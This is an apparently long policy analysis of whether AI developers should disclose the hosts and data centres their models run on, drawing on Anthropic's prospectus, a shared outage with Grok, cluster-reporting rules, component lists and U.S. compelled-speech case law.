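American securities law requires a company that offers shares to the public to describe its material risks and contracts. Investors who buy in the offering can sue over a material misstatement without proving that it was deliberate, which gives the company a strong reason to be accurate. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft registration statement to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). It filed the public version in October and an amended version on 2 November.

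The amended statement puts Anthropic's total commitments at about $895.4 billion. According to the extracts in *Anthropic, Amended* (2026), by Cape Fear Advisors, a financial newsletter, $213.8 billion of this is in arrangements that one side can terminate or that depend on unmet conditions, including a supplier's ability "to secure financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals". Nearly a quarter of the total may therefore never turn into working computers.

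The statement also names suppliers and describes some of the conditions:

| Supplier | Condition or right to leave |
|---|---|
| SpaceX | Either side can end each of two agreements on 90 days' notice, after initial periods that finish in January and March 2027 |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion of the commitment ends if Lambda doesn't secure a lease on its facility |
| Nscale | Must use "best efforts" to obtain financing |
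| AMD | Depends on terms for pricing, financing and capacity |

The SpaceX entry adds to what SpaceX's own prospectus had disclosed. The two agreements will cost Anthropic about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. SpaceX could not withdraw the first block of capacity before about April 2027 or the second before about the end of May. Very little of the conditional capacity will have arrived by then, since Anthropic expects to pay only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion by the end of September 2027. The SpaceX capacity, which is Anthropic's most easily cancelled supply, could therefore end well before much of the supply that might replace it begins.

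A bank deciding whether to rely on Claude could learn from this that SpaceX matters, when the risk of losing it begins, and that some of the intended replacements depend on other companies' ability to borrow. Anthropic lists the last point as a risk factor, warning that contracted capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered" if its suppliers can't get financing.

The bank would still have to infer who some providers are. Anthropic disclosed that it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments in the third quarter, about half of its compute and infrastructure expense, but not who supplied it. SpaceX disclosed $5,028 million of revenue in the same quarter from an unnamed "Customer B". American accounting rules require a company to report when a customer provides a tenth or more of its revenue, but not to name the customer. Bloomberg reported on 29 October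 that Customer B was Anthropic. The newsletter went no further than that report, but the amounts match so closely that the short-term supplier was very probably SpaceX.

Suppliers' filings reveal the least about the biggest deals. Cape Fear Advisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, found that Anthropic's two largest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, appear in those companies' accounts only as part of larger totals. Google's cloud backlog runs to hundreds of billions of dollars, so it can include even an enormous contract without identifying it. SpaceX described its smaller agreement separately because the agreement was large for SpaceX. How much the public learns about a deal therefore depends partly on the supplier's size.

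Investors also want different things from this information than a hospital does. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, raised the company's score for "compute independence" from 5 to 8 after SpaceX disclosed the Colossus contract, partly because a fixed price is easier to analyse than a fluctuating one. It also noted that the supplier was a direct competitor and that the contract had a 90-day exit, and estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion. A hospital's main concern is the prospect of such a move, which a predictable price does not reduce.

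The larger problem is that securities law ranks suppliers by the money involved. A log-in service or content-delivery network might cost a developer a tiny fraction of what it pays for chips, so investors may never hear about it, even though its failure could stop every request. Dollar commitments also don't show how much of Claude's traffic runs at each site, or whether another site could take over.

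Disclosure can also come late. When Claude and Grok failed together on 3 September 2026, Anthropic's statement was still confidential, although SpaceX's prospectus had already shown that the two services used the same sites. Listed companies update their accounts every quarter and must usually report a new or terminated material contract within four business days. But the four-day rule excludes most contracts made in the ordinary course of business, and companies can redact terms that are commercially sensitive and not material. A developer that stays private doesn't have to publish any of this.

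### Reports on computing clusters

Executive Order 14110 took a more direct approach by requiring reports on the existence, location and total computing power of each large computing cluster. The requirement covered clusters that passed 10^20 operations per second, were housed in a single data centre and had internal connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. These conditions applied until the Commerce Department wrote its own definition.

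An Nvidia H100 can theoretically perform about 10^15 operations per second with 16-bit numbers, and twice as many with 8-bit numbers. The threshold was therefore about 100,000 of these chips if counted with 16-bit numbers, or 50,000 with 8-bit numbers. Colossus 1, which Epoch AI estimates to be equivalent to 276,000 H100s, would have qualified. A site with 20,000 H100s would not have, even if it ran a popular AI service.

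In September 2024, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule. It would have required companies to report every quarter if they planned, within the next six months, to acquire a cluster above the threshold or to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The proposal kept the computing threshold but raised the connection speed threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The Bureau would have sent companies that reported such plans questions to answer within 30 days. Its list of likely topics was much more about models than buildings, so how much companies disclosed about their clusters would have depended on the questionnaires. The answers would have been confidential.

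The Bureau never finalised the rule, and President Trump revoked the order four months after the proposal came out.

If the rule had survived, it would have given officials an accurate list of the biggest sites and their owners. It would have been less useful for finding shared dependencies, because neither the order nor the proposal required owners to report which models ran on a cluster or who rented it. SpaceX could have reported Colossus 1 without mentioning Anthropic. The existence of these sites is also the easiest fact to establish independently. A building that uses 340 megawatts is hard to hide, and Epoch AI could estimate the capacity of Colossus 1 without regulatory powers.

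A separate Commerce proposal, from January 2024, would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and to report any who trained a large model that could help with malicious hacking. The host would have named its customer, the reverse of the usual disclosure. But the proposal covered only foreign customers and only training, and Commerce had not finalised it when Trump revoked the order. A version that covered inference for any large AI service would directly reveal which services share a host, but it would also make cloud companies report on their customers.

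### Lists of components

A software bill of materials is a list of the components inside a program. The Commerce Department set out a minimum version in 2021, which includes the supplier, name, version and identifier of each component, how the components depend on one another, who wrote the list, and when. That December, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into thousands of products. Many organisations spent weeks trying to find out whether they used it, when they could have searched for its name if they had had complete lists.

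From 11 December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most software and connected devices sold in the Union to list the components in their products. The list must cover at least the components that the product uses directly, and manufacturers must show it to authorities on request but don't have to publish it. Some of the Act's other duties began earlier, and Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) includes the Act's new reporting obligations among the main developments of the third quarter. The Act mostly doesn't cover AI services that people use only through a website.

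The two main formats for bills of materials, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI models and their training data. These fields could reveal a kind of shared dependency that financial registers don't record. If ten medical products contain the same open-weight model, a flaw in it could affect all ten, even if each manufacturer runs its own copy on its own computers. A search of the products' component lists would show that they share the model.

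However, component lists are a poor guide to hosting. A manufacturer writes the list when it releases a version of its software, but a developer can later move a service between data centres in minutes. A company could use CycloneDX to name its hosts, since the format can describe outside services as well as components, but the Cyber Resilience Act's minimum doesn't require that. The list for an app built on ChatGPT might include the code that contacts OpenAI's servers, but not the company that owns those servers.

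The documentation rules in the EU's AI Act have the same gap. A provider of a general-purpose model can document its training computation without stating where the computers were or who owned them. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, require a description of the hardware the system is meant to run on. A natural answer would be "eight Nvidia H100s", which would not identify the data centre. These rules are not yet fully in effect because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, has revised the Act's timetable.

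The table compares the regimes as they apply, or would have applied, to an AI service.

| Regime | Who files | Who reads it | Layers named | How often updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU register under DORA | Financial firms | National and European financial supervisors | Direct providers; for critical functions, also subcontractors such as clouds and data centres | Kept current and filed yearly |
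| UK critical third parties | Designated providers, currently nine | Bank of England and two other financial regulators | The provider's own technology and key subcontractors | Self-assessment every year |
| US securities filings | Companies that offer shares to the public or are listed | Everyone | Suppliers that matter financially, mostly of chips and computing capacity | Quarterly, with some contracts reported within four business days |
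| US cluster reports (abandoned) | Owners and buyers of very large clusters | Commerce Department | The cluster's owner, location and capacity, but not its tenants | Quarterly, under the 2024 proposal |
| Software component lists under the Cyber Resilience Act (from December 2027) | Makers of software and connected devices | Authorities on request | Software components, possibly including models, but not hosts | With new versions of the product |
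| EU AI Act documentation for general-purpose models | Model providers | AI Office on request | Amount of computing used for training, but not who supplied it | Kept up to date |

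## Whether AI developers should have to name their providers

None of the frontier AI laws requires developers to name the companies that host their models, and nobody appears to have proposed including those names in safety reports. The argument for requiring this has to rely on writing about outages, bank suppliers and computing clusters. Its most doubtful claims are that nobody can currently tell which providers developers share and that lists from developers would reveal this.

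### What the laws and bills leave out

SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not require developers to disclose in their transparency reports where a model runs. The law encourages developers to disclose more than the minimum, so a company could name its hosts voluntarily. New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, and the EU's documentation rules cover the amount of computing used for training but not who supplied it.

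The July text of the U.S. House's FRONTIER Act would require a large developer to register with the Commerce Department. The developer would give its business names, its American offices, three contacts and, if it is privately held, everyone who owns at least 5 per cent of it. It would not have to name the owner of the building where its model runs. Commerce could add questions to incident reports by regulation, but those reports cover only critical safety incidents, which do not include ordinary outages.

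Hashim and colleagues describe three serious federal proposals as of 4 December, all of which focus on evaluating advanced models and blocking dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so a state could still act on infrastructure before the federal government does.

Advocates have also had other priorities. On 16 September 2026, two weeks after Claude, Grok and ChatGPT failed on the same morning, more than fifteen advocacy groups wrote to Senate leaders with what they called a minimum threshold for federal law. In the letter, published by ARI (2026), they asked for binding standards set by government, independent evaluations and freedom for states to go further. They mentioned the summer's incidents with AI agents but not the outages, and proposed no requirements concerning hosts.

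The closest American precedent is a proposal the Commerce Department made in September 2024 and later abandoned. Insurance Journal described it as covering both AI developers and cloud providers, but it would not have linked models to the clusters they ran on.

An argument for making developers name their providers needs five premises:

1. If several major models failed at once, or an attacker compromised them together, the public would suffer serious harm.
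2. No single customer or developer can see which services share a provider.
3. Companies' existing filings don't reveal it.
4. Reports by developers would reveal it.
5. The benefit would exceed the cost.

### The harm from a joint failure

SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, which it limits to cases where the model itself gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An outage doesn't qualify, however many people it harms, because a model that has stopped working does none of these things.

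This is a sound objection to putting an outage rule into SB 53 without changing its definitions. But a legislature could write a separate definition for infrastructure, based on disruption to essential services. The objection also doesn't apply to theft. An attacker who took over a shared host's management systems might reach two developers' weights in one break-in, and could then use the models for the weapons and cyberattacks that the statute describes.

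The harm from outages is still mostly a forecast. *Who governs AI infrastructure when its financing fails?* (Wee, 2026) reports that about half of England's National Health Service trusts have access to AI that helps doctors read chest X-rays, and that 86 per cent of British financial firms say they use AI. Many of those systems are probably specialised programs that don't depend on ChatGPT or Claude. No deaths or injuries seem to have been reported from the failures of 3 September.

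Suppose 20 million people each lost half an hour of work that morning, and their time was worth $40 an hour. The loss would be $400 million, though people would have made up some of it later in the day. A loss of that size could justify some paperwork, but not supervising AI companies as closely as banks.

### Who can see a shared provider

A hospital or bank often contracts with an AI supplier that is, in Wee's account, several steps removed from the data centre's owner and its lenders. The supplier knows its own hosts but not its competitors'. The Financial Stability Board lists dependence on outside suppliers among the vulnerabilities that authorities find hardest to monitor, because they lack data and suppliers aren't transparent.

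Some companies can see part of the overlap, so it is not strictly true that nobody can. SpaceX knows which outside developers rent the sites where it runs Grok. Google knows that its data centres serve both Gemini and Claude. A large bank that buys two AI services could also insist that both suppliers name their hosts before it signs.

This is closer to true further down the supply chain. For example, two developers might rent machines from different cloud companies that both lease data center space from the same landlord.

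| Party | What it knows | What it usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Which AI services it buys | Where they run |
| Developer | Its own hosts, and how well it could do without each | Its competitors' hosts |
| Cloud company | Its tenants and the buildings it uses | Whether a tenant could move its work elsewhere |
| Landlord | Its tenants, power supply and cooling | Which models run on the machines inside |

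A fire in the landlord's building could stop both AI services, and none of these parties could predict that from its own records. Someone would have to combine the records, but a small clinic has no power to demand them, and competing developers are unlikely to exchange them.

### What filings already reveal

The Memphis connection was public more than three months before the outage, in the SpaceX prospectus that Willison quoted on 20 May. A customer who used Grok as a backup for Claude could have learned of it there.

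*Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with the filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts. Of the eighteen relationships it counted, four appear by name in both sides' filings, eight only in Anthropic's prospectus, four only in the other company's filings, and two in neither. A reader needs only one side to name the other, which happened in sixteen cases, so the count of four understates how much the filings disclose.

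Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion over seven years to Akamai, whose network carries and filters internet traffic, but Anthropic's prospectus doesn't mention the company. Akamai disclosed the deal itself because the yearly payments are worth about 39 per cent of its revenue. Alphabet, which gets only about 4 per cent of its revenue from Anthropic, refers to it as "a private company". In general, a supplier is most likely to name a customer whose payments are large relative to the supplier's sales, although Amazon names Anthropic even though their deal is a still smaller part of its revenue. A cheap but essential service could therefore go unnamed by both the developer and the supplier.

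The eighteen relationships also exclude any that left no public trace. Finding an overlap between Claude's suppliers and a competitor's requires an equally good record of the competitor's suppliers. Filings therefore reveal most of the major providers for a company that has just gone public, fewer of the small ones, and almost nothing about which workloads run where.

### What developers' lists would add

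One objection is that a list would go out of date within hours. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes software that Anthropic spent years building to place each job on the most suitable chips and clouds. Semafor reported that Anthropic trains models on some of Amazon's chips in the evening and pauses that work by day, when more people are using Claude. The set of machines running Claude therefore changes over the course of a day.

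A regulator doesn't need to know where each job is, though. The list of sites that a developer can use changes only when it signs or ends a contract, or when a new building opens. The other useful fact is how well the service would cope without one of them. If a site has a share s of a service's total capacity, and peak demand is a share d of that capacity, then after losing the site the service can meet

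share of peak demand met = (1 − s) / d, up to a maximum of 100 per cent

With peak demand at 80 per cent of capacity, losing a site with a tenth of the capacity leaves enough for everyone. Losing a quarter leaves enough for 94 per cent of demand, and losing half leaves enough for 63 per cent. These figures don't change each time the software moves a job.

The formula gives too high a figure if the remaining machines can't all run the same model. Anthropic uses chips designed by Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, and software written for one kind needs changes to run on another. The developer could also switch machines used for training in the evening to answering users, but far fewer of these are available during working hours. A developer should therefore report the result of a test and the time of day it was run, and use the formula only to check that the result is plausible.

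Another objection is that safety reports describe models, while the providers depend on how a model is deployed. Amazon and Google resell Claude through their own clouds. *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (McEachran, 2026) reports that 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 went through the two companies. Two hospitals can use the same version of Claude through different machines, networks and log-in systems. Neither Amazon nor Google reported a cloud outage on 3 September, so customers who bought Claude through them may have had no trouble that morning. If anyone can download a model's weights, its developer may not know who hosts it.

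This is a good reason to keep hosts out of the report on each model, but not to exempt developers. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposed regulating large developers as companies instead of regulating particular models or uses. Although that proposal isn't about infrastructure, a developer could likewise file one register for the whole company, with a separate entry for each way it sells access. SB 53's quarterly summary of risks from internal use already follows roughly this pattern. When a cloud company resells access on its own machines, it would be better for the cloud company to report it.

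Readers would also learn little from names alone. Anthropic already calls Amazon its "primary training and cloud provider for mission-critical workloads", but a hospital can't tell from this whether losing Amazon would stop a tenth of Claude's traffic or most of it. Two developers could both name Amazon and share hardly any risk, because one might use it for 5 per cent of its traffic in Oregon and the other for 60 per cent in Virginia.

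Names of places can mislead in the same way. Amazon's Project Rainier, which runs Claude, sounds like a single data centre, but Semafor's source said it was spread across Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Conversely, Grok's status page lists separate services for the eastern and western United States, but the two regions were probably not independent. Xinhua reported that both had trouble on 3 September, when SpaceXAI's one confirmed failure was in Memphis.

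The remaining objection is that others could report more accurately. A cloud company bills for every machine, so it knows what each tenant rents and in which building. A health or banking regulator knows which uses of AI matter most. But the cloud company can't tell whether a tenant could manage without it, and a banking regulator has no authority over what a hospital uses. Reports from both the developer and the provider would be better than either alone, because officials could compare them. If SpaceX listed Anthropic as a tenant in Memphis and Anthropic left Memphis out, officials would know that one of them had made a mistake.

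### Whether the benefit would exceed the cost

The paperwork would be cheap. If ten developers each needed two people to keep their entries current, at $400,000 a year per person, the total would be $8 million a year. If a joint outage costs $400 million, as estimated earlier, the register would cover this expense by preventing one every fifty years. This calculation leaves out the regulator's staff and the larger costs of exposing companies' plans and weak points to competitors and attackers.

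But a register prevents nothing unless someone acts on it. A hospital has to choose a different backup, or a developer has to add capacity, and both cost far more than the paperwork. If every customer who left one crowded host moved to the same alternative, they would still share a single host. A register also wouldn't help with separate failures in the same few hours, which, as CircleID noted, can cause an organisation much the same trouble as a shared failure. A hospital that can't tolerate any interruption needs a way of working without AI, whatever the register shows.

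The premise probably holds for a short register of only the most widely used services. It is doubtful for a list of every supplier, which would cost more to maintain and have fewer readers.

### What a useful entry would contain

The table shows one possible entry, filled in with public information about Claude's use of SpaceX's Memphis sites. PitchBook (2026) gives the capacity and an estimated cost for an emergency move.

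| Field | Claude at SpaceX's Memphis sites |
|---|---|
| Products that use the site, and how customers buy them | Not public |
| Provider and its role | SpaceX, through SpaceXAI, which owns the chips |
| Location, with power and network connections | Colossus 1 and Colossus II; what the two have in common is not public |
| Capacity | More than 220,000 graphics processors and 300 megawatts |
| Highest share of each product's traffic in the past quarter | Not public |
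| Share of peak demand that other sites could meet, and how soon | Not public |
| Date and result of the last test of this | Not public |
| Notice that each side must give | 90 days, after initial periods that end in January and March 2027 |
| What a permanent move would need | Replacement capacity; estimated cost of $3 billion to $5 billion |
| Other AI services at the site | Grok; any others are not public |
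| Who can disconnect the machines, and how to reach them at night | Not public |
| Date of the last change to the entry | No entry exists |

Public sources give the contract terms and the size of the site but almost nothing about its operations, which determine whether a failure in Memphis would affect a hospital in Ohio. A developer could provide most of the missing information from its own records. It might not know who the other tenants are or every detail of the power supply, so the provider should disclose those.

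The field on permanent moves is easy to underestimate. Wee notes that moving a service may require data, encryption keys, licences, staff and replacement capacity, and that the new service may need testing before anyone relies on it. Someone also has to pay for the old service in the meantime. When UKCloud, which hosted services for British public bodies, went into compulsory liquidation in October 2022, the Cabinet Office provided £20 million in working capital. By February 2023, its customers had moved and its services had ceased, reportedly without unexpected disruption. With public funding, this took about four months, longer than the notice period in the SpaceX contract.

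A developer could update the traffic figures every quarter. It should report a new host sooner, perhaps within a week, if the host will handle more than a tenth of a product's traffic.

### Four designs and the morning of 3 September

Information came out slowly that day. At 8:36 a.m. Pacific time, *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) reported that all three services were down and that this was unusual. Three hours later, CircleID reported that no company had identified a common cause. SpaceXAI confirmed the Memphis outage only after that.

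The table shows what each design would have changed, assuming that companies had kept their entries current.

| Design | Before the outage | That morning | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public list | Anyone could see that Claude and Grok shared Memphis, and whether ChatGPT did too | Customers could check the list as soon as one service failed | Little new |
| Confidential register | Officials could see the overlap and question Anthropic about its spare capacity | Officials could see within minutes which other services might be at risk | Officials could compare Anthropic's entry with what happened |
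| Reporting by providers | Officials would know SpaceX's tenants, but not how far each relied on Memphis | SpaceX could tell officials which tenants had lost capacity | Officials would have SpaceX's account of the cause |
| Disclosure after an incident | Nothing | Nothing | The public would learn what failed and whom it affected, perhaps by 6 September |

A public list would help customers most, because they could choose their backups without asking anyone. For Claude and Grok, it would have added little except convenience, since SpaceX's prospectus had already disclosed the connection. It would mainly have shown whether OpenAI also used Memphis. If OpenAI didn't, a customer who had lost access to Claude could have switched to ChatGPT that morning without worrying that the same fault would stop both. That customer would still have had problems from 7:43, when ChatGPT's own routing error began.

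A confidential register could hold more, including test results and contacts for an emergency shutdown. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024) argues more generally that developers should report safety-critical information to government, civil society and one another, because developers could then manage risks better and policymakers could write better-targeted rules. But customers would learn nothing from a confidential register, so they would go on buying backups that fail together unless officials warned them.

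Officials could reduce that problem by telling customers only whether two AI services' shared exposure is low, moderate or high, without naming any site. A hospital, for example, could ask about the two services it buys. Officials would have to limit each customer to services it actually uses, because ten major services make only 45 pairs, and someone who could ask about every pair would learn a good deal about which services share infrastructure. A customer relying on both Claude and Grok would have learned of their shared exposure even from a three-level answer.

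Requiring providers to report their tenants would produce the most accurate list and would cover companies that train no models. SpaceX would have known before anyone else which partners the Memphis failure affected. But a rule that covered only very large clusters, as the 2023 executive order did, would miss content-delivery networks and log-in services. Officials would also struggle to enforce provider reporting against hosts abroad, but they could require developers that sell to American customers to list their foreign hosts as a condition of doing business.

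Disclosure after an incident is the least intrusive design. A developer or host would have a set time to name the facility that failed, the services affected and the cause. Under the 72-hour deadline that the FRONTIER Act's July text uses for safety incidents, this disclosure would have been due on 6 September. Three months later, nobody outside the companies knows for certain whether the Memphis facility caused Claude's outage. But customers would learn about a shared provider only after it had failed them, and a facility that fails once in five years would produce very few disclosures.

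A legislature could combine these options, starting with disclosure after incidents. This would need little new administration, and the reports would show how often shared providers cause joint failures, which is the main unknown in the estimate of benefits. A confidential register, with entries confirmed by providers, could follow for services above a certain reach, such as the EU Act's threshold of 10,000 registered business users. If the incident reports showed that nearly all joint failures were coincidences, the register would be hard to justify as a way to reduce outages, and its supporters would have to rely on the risk of theft from a shared host.

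## Trade secrets, competition and compelled speech

A developer that publishes more about its models may help its competitors. American courts may also treat a law that forces it to publish as a limit on free speech. The strength of both objections depends on which facts the law requires and who will read them.

### Why companies stay silent

In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately showed that suspicious buyers can force sellers to reveal everything they can prove. This gave economists a reason to think that disclosure laws were unnecessary.

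Suppose a customer would pay a developer between nothing and $100 million a year, depending on how well its safeguards work, and every value in between is equally likely. The developer knows the true value and can prove it. If all developers kept quiet, the customer would offer the average, $50 million. Any developer with safeguards worth more than that would prove it and get a better price. The customer would then know that the silent developers' safeguards were worth at most $50 million, and would offer them $25 million. Developers with safeguards worth more than $25 million would then disclose too, and this would repeat until the customer took silence to mean that a developer's safeguards were worthless.

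Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) explained why this process often stops early. Suppose that proving the value also shows rivals how the safeguards work, which costs the developer an amount c in lost business. If developers worth less than some value t stay silent, the customer offers them the average, t/2. A developer worth exactly t must do equally well either way, so

t − c = t/2, which gives t = 2c

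If disclosure costs $20 million, developers worth less than $40 million stay silent and receive $20 million each. At $40 million, four fifths of developers stay silent, and at $50 million or more, nobody discloses. The customer can no longer treat silence as proof of bad safeguards, because some silent developers have fairly good ones and are protecting them from imitators.

The theory doesn't by itself justify a disclosure law. In the example, silent developers get the right price on average, so customers as a group lose nothing, while a mandate would impose the cost c on everyone. The better argument for a mandate is that a model can harm people who never bought it, and they can't respond to the risk by paying less. AI also doesn't meet the theory's conditions, because customers can't easily check a safety claim or tell whether a silent developer is hiding a bad test result or never ran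 the test.

A law can also reduce what developers lose by disclosing. If it applies to all competitors, each learns from the others, although the leader has the most to lose and a foreign laboratory outside the law's reach can learn from the disclosures without making any itself. If the report goes to a regulator in confidence, rivals learn little and that loss, c, may be close to zero.

### What rivals would learn

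American law protects information as a trade secret if it is valuable because competitors don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A fact that a company has published in a press release or prospectus doesn't qualify. The table sorts the information that AI reports might contain by how much a rival could still gain from it.

| Content | What rivals already know | Sensitivity of the rest |
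|---|---|---|
| Training methods and computation | Outside estimates of computation; occasional hints about how models are related | High |
| Test scores | Benchmark scores, which developers publish with most releases | Low after release, higher before it |
| Safeguards | The general types, from system cards | Fairly low for competition; details matter more for security |
| Supplier names | The largest suppliers, from prospectuses and announcements | Low for big suppliers, higher while a deal is under negotiation |
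| Prices paid to suppliers | A few large contracts, such as Anthropic's with SpaceX | High |
| Capacity | Total commitments and the size of some sites | Moderate; high for each site's share of traffic and for future plans |

Of the information a developer might disclose, training methods are the most valuable for a rival to copy. A training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million, so a method that cuts computation by a tenth saves about $14 million per run, for the developer or for a rival that copies it. But SB 53 doesn't require developers to disclose their training methods or computation, and the EU requires them to give documentation on both to the AI Office, not the public.

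Companies are less protective of test scores because good ones attract customers. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for its Mythos model, including a large jump in hacking ability, before releasing the model. The company also said that staff using the model had become four times as productive on average. Developers evidently don't regard all such information as secret, though they prefer to choose when to release it.

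The timing of a disclosure can matter more than its content. If a developer states that an internal model belongs to a new family, rivals could learn about a large training run months before the launch. The paper therefore suggests giving such facts to auditors and regulators first and to the public after a short delay. A delay works well for facts that lose their commercial value quickly, but not for a training method that stays useful for years.

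Developers have a weak case for keeping the names of their main infrastructure hosts secret. SpaceX's prospectus disclosed that Anthropic rents SpaceX's Memphis sites, along with the monthly rent. The case for keeping prices secret is stronger, because another cloud company bidding for Anthropic's business could use the rent figure as its starting point. A register of dependencies can omit prices, but it needs each site's share of traffic. Those shares would show rivals where a developer is short of capacity, so they belong in a confidential version of the register.

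### How the laws protect secrets

SB 53, in AGORA's copy, lets developers redact what they publish when "necessary" to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. A developer must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy allows. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years, but doesn't have to send it to anyone. The law creates no procedure for challenging a redaction. The Attorney General could presumably seek the original text in an investigation, but would first need some reason to suspect the redaction.

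The state must also keep some information confidential. Employees' reports are exempt from public-records law, as are incident reports and internal-use summaries. The Office of Emergency Services must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. When sending an incident report to the legislature or the federal government, the office or the Attorney General must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets.

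Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, a developer that redacted a transparency report would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. Very large developers would also have to publish their licensed assessors' reports, redacting them only as far as "reasonably necessary". If the Under Secretary, the U.S. Attorney General or a participating state attorney general thought one of those redactions too broad, the Under Secretary would have 30 days to review it and could read the original privately. Publishing an over-redacted report could cost the developer up to $1 million a day.

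That review procedure covers only the assessors' reports, not the developer's own transparency reports, where a company has more reason to hide embarrassing results. The bill's express exemption from freedom-of-information requests also covers only the assessors' reports, so Commerce would have to rely on the general federal exemption for trade secrets and confidential business information to withhold unredacted transparency reports. The bill is also confused about yearly compliance audits. One clause gives Commerce only a redacted audit report, while another seems to require an unredacted copy of anything a developer redacts before publication.

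The bill is more careful with auditors, who could see every unredacted document they reasonably needed. The developer could make them read these documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying. A developer could also delay publishing its report on a model released only to customers bound to confidentiality for security reasons, provided that Commerce got the report on time.

The main danger in all these rules is over-redaction. A developer faces little risk under SB 53 for redacting too much but may permanently lose a secret by redacting too little, so a cautious lawyer will redact anything doubtful. The results can be severe even when an evaluator acts in good faith, as when METR had to publish its October assessment without most of its best evidence.

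Readers' suspicion can limit the harm done by redactions if readers know what kind of information was removed. If a developer labels a redaction "success rate of attacks on our biology safeguards", readers may reasonably suspect that the rate is high, so the developer has a reason to publish it if it is low. A label such as "commercially sensitive information" gives the developer no such reason. Regulators should therefore require specific labels and check some of the redactions. If a developer made 20 unjustified redactions and officials checked a random tenth of all its redactions, they would have about an 88 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 20.

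### The objection that disclosure is compelled speech

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as to silence them, and it protects companies too. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) describes three tests that a court might apply to a disclosure law.

| Test | When it applies | What the state has to show |
|---|---|---|
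| *Zauderer*, from a 1985 case about a lawyer's advertisements | Factual, uncontroversial commercial statements | The duty is reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome |
| *Central Hudson*, from a 1980 case about an electricity company | Other commercial speech | The law directly advances a substantial interest and goes no further than necessary |
| Strict scrutiny | Most other speech that the government compels | The law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest |

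Courts usually uphold disclosure laws under the most lenient test but rarely under the strictest. Until recently, they tended to apply the lenient test to laws requiring factual statements from businesses. In 2018, the Supreme Court refused to apply it to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was a controversial topic. Companies have since argued that many other subjects are controversial too. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, has accepted this argument even for warnings about cancer risk from the weedkiller glyphosate, because scientists disagreed about the risk.

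The Ninth Circuit's most important ruling for AI concerned a California law on social media. The law required large platforms to tell the state twice a year whether and how they defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content, and what they did about it. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Smith (2024), writing for a three-judge panel, held that these reports were not commercial speech, because they proposed no transaction and would make a company reveal its opinions on "intensely debated and politically fraught topics". This was so even though a platform with no policy on a topic could say that it had none. The panel applied strict scrutiny and blocked the provisions, partly because California could have asked for less, such as whether a platform moderated a category at all.

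Smith also rejected the idea that a fact is commercial whenever customers might care about it. By that standard, a state could make a platform publish its managers' political affiliations. But the opinion accepted that a company's existing terms of service may be commercial speech, and it didn't decide whether a state may require companies to describe how they enforce those terms.

In a separate case described by Sokhansanj and Arnold, the Ninth Circuit blocked a California requirement that online services report on the risks their products pose to children and their plans to reduce those risks. That requirement is closer to SB 53 than the social media law is, because both require companies to assess a danger. The court objected that businesses would have to give opinions on which online content was harmful.

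### xAI's lawsuit over training data

No developer appears to have challenged SB 53 in court. The closest case concerns another California law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a high-level summary of the data they used to train generative AI. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the data's sources or owners, its approximate size, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material.

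xAI sued in December 2025, days before the law took effect. According to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025), the company called the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". In its request for a preliminary injunction, which would have suspended enforcement during the case, xAI argued that the law was too vague, compelled speech and took its property without compensation.

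Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request for an injunction on 4 March 2026. He considered the summaries commercial speech because they help people choose between models, according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A customer might want to know, for example, whether a developer had trained its model on medical data. He applied the intermediate *Central Hudson* test and found that xAI had shown a "distinct possibility" of winning but not a likelihood. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism of the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals".

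Other evidence weakens xAI's trade-secret claim. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2026) argued that xAI had complied without apparent harm to its business. Publishing a summary may be harmless, or xAI's may have been too vague to reveal much. Either explanation is hard to reconcile with the company's prediction that compliance would destroy its trade secrets.

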